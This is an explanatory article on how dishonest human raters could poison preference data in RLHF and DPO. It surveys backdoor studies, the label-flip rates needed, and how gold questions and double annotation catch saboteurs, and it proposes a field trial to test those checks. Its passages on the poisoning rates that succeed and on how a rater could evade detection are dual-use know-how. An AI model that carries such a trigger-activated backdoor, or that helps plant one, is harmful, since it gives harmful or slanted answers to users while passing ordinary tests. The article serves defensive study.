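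False labels on close comparisons can also decide which response wins. Suppose the phone's promoter and some accomplices supply 20% of the labels on a subject and always choose the response that favors the phone. The first row of the table shows a pair on which honest raters are evenly divided, and the second row shows a pair on which only 5% of them choose that response.

| Honest raters who choose the phone-friendly response | All raters who choose it | Change in its lead in score |
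|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | From 0 to +0.41 |
| 5% | 24% | From −2.94 to −1.15 |

The last column gives the difference in scores at which the reward model's estimate would match the labels. The difference changes more on the clear pair, but the phone-friendly response still loses there. On the contested pair, the phone-friendly response goes from a tie to a win, so training for high scores would favour it.

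A requester could add some contested comparisons to the gold questions and look for raters who always favor the same side. This check has the same limits as the one that uses mixed reviews.

### How many false labels change a model

Most experiments on false preference labels have studied *backdoors*, which make a model give harmful answers when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They did this by altering a random share of an existing Anthropic dataset.

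False labels easily corrupted their reward models but not their finished language models. The annotator labels the responses used to train the reward model, which then scores the language model's own responses during PPO. The false labels were also almost undetectable in ordinary testing. Even when 10% of the labels were false, the reward models were as accurate as before on prompts without the trigger.

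Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used newer models and tested DPO as well as PPO. They also corrupted supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns from example answers, by replacing 0.5% of the refusal examples with harmful answers.

| Study and training method | False preference labels | Result when the trigger was present |
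|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 0.5% | The reward model's accuracy fell from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model and PPO | 5% | The finished model gave harmful answers on subjects of all kinds |
| Rando and Tramèr, the same with one harmful topic | 3% | The attack worked on that topic but spread little to others |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2% | The attack always worked |
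| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model and PPO | 5% | No meaningful effect |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO after corrupted fine-tuning | 1% or less | The attack nearly always worked |

The two studies disagree about PPO at 5%, perhaps because of differences in their models or training settings. Rando and Tramèr also used their altered data in the fine-tuning stage, and Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO attacks succeed when both stages are corrupt. But this may not explain the disagreement, because Rando and Tramèr write that their attack works even when the fine-tuning data is clean.

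The best-supported recent rate for false preference labels alone is 2%, with DPO. Sanderson and colleagues found it in the smallest of the four models they studied, after falsifying labels chosen at random. More careful selection can lower the rate. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on inspecting reward models, cites earlier work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels, chosen with methods for finding suitable ones. According to *SAFER*, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) showed that a backdoor could be planted through DPO with 0.5% of the data. A rater sees only the comparisons the company assigns, so these figures probably overstate what one person can do.

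There is no sharp threshold below which false labels are harmless. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found that the effect of an attack rose log-linearly with the share of corrupted data. Larger models weren't always more resistant.

The promoter of the phone wants a slant that appears whenever anybody asks about phones, which is also rather different from a backdoor. The evidence on slanted content comes from higher rates of corruption. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured a response that was negative about AI over one with similar information but without that stance. The models learned that preference on nearly all the corrupted training pairs, but it only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

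Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got a stronger effect with false facts in *LLM Hypnosis*. When they inserted corrupted feedback directly as 10% of a 2,000-item set, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. They focus mainly on ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers, not paid raters, and a single user would rarely supply a tenth of a company's feedback.

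### Whether the share or the number matters

A larger dataset reduces the damage any one rater can do if that damage depends on the share of labels that are false. If it depends on the number of false labels instead, a few hundred could be dangerous in a dataset of any size.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite a proof that attackers who add corrupted pairs need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also reports that such attackers may need a large number of pairs. For attackers who only flip labels, Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified form of DPO. Each flip changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, whose size is at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the training method. To steer the model exactly to a chosen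 target, the attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where $\lVert g\rVert$ measures how strongly the original data pulls the model away from that target. That pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so for a given target it should grow roughly in proportion to the dataset, which again makes the share the thing to watch.

Hillel and colleagues, however, point to recent findings that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion of a training corpus. This is unsettled for preference labels in full-sized models, but the evidence so far on preference labels suggests that the proportion matters more.

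### What 2% means for a single rater

With a target share of 2%, the coverage formula gives a 32% chance that nineteen random gold questions include a target, the same as for the phone complaints. With a share of 0.5%, the chance is 9%, and the requester needs 598 questions to raise it to 95%.

Those figures apply if every rater falsifies 2% of their own labels. A single dishonest rater would have to falsify a much larger share of their own to corrupt 2% of the whole dataset. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 professional annotators. If they shared the work equally, each would supply 3.4% of the labels, so one person would have to falsify 58% of their own to reach 2%. Random gold questions would almost certainly get that person removed. To reach 0.5%, the rater would have to falsify 14.5%. Nineteen random gold questions would then include at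 least one falsified item about 95% of the time, but a rater who made no other mistakes would still have only about a 12% chance of being removed under the 70% rule.

In a team like this, a rater who is honest on most items is therefore unlikely to plant a backdoor alone if it takes the same share of false labels that has worked when the labels were chosen at random. Several raters could divide the false labels among themselves, and a slant on one narrow subject might need fewer false labels.

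The calculation also assumes that the gold questions include target items. In the Anthropic dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the two responses. An attacker in that position can put the trigger only in their own prompts. Gold questions written by someone else won't contain it, so the chance of testing the attacker on a target item is zero. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator who can change only the labels "arguably the most realistic scenario". This annotator can't add a trigger and would have to work with the prompts they are given.

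### How developers check preference labels

Published practice varies widely. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody looked for false labels, which they considered true to the Anthropic process they were modelling. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes the current system as an honour code combined with cumbersome expert checks. Liu and colleagues add that a company probably can't do much about quality once a supplier has delivered the labels, which is a reason to check them while annotation is under way.

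The Cheems team checks label quality by having two annotators label each prompt independently and requiring 90% agreement. The annotators discuss any differences using written guidelines, not personal taste, and pass serious disputes to the data teams and finally to the developers. Reviewers then check the results in several layers. An annotator completes only about 40 comparisons a day, each between three responses, so the work is slower and more expensive than tagging reviews.

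This process should expose many clumsy false labels, because a second person sees every item. It is weaker on contested comparisons, where a saboteur could argue for the false label in the discussion. The 90% rule wouldn't by itself stop someone who falsifies 2% of their answers.

The team also assigns prompts according to annotators' subject knowledge and past performance. That probably improves the labels, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment. A rater who is honest on most items but not all has a good record, and one who also claims to know about phones is more likely to receive the questions about phones.

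### What nobody appears to have tested

No published field trial appears to have tested gold questions against preference raters who are dishonest only on selected items. Researchers who study corrupted preference data usually alter existing datasets, so no rater has to pass gold questions or risks losing a job. The Prolific experiment tested paid participants with gold questions but included no saboteurs.

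A trial could test how well different checks catch raters who are paid to bias some of their labels. Researchers could recruit raters for an ordinary preference job and secretly offer a random half of them a bonus for each label that favours a certain company and passes the checks. Some raters would face gold questions chosen because their answers are certain, others would face gold questions drawn from contested comparisons, and others would have their labels audited or checked against a second rater's. The researchers would know which labels they had offered to pay for, so they could count how many each check caught and how many honest raters it removed. They could then train a model on the remaining labels and test whether it favoured the company.
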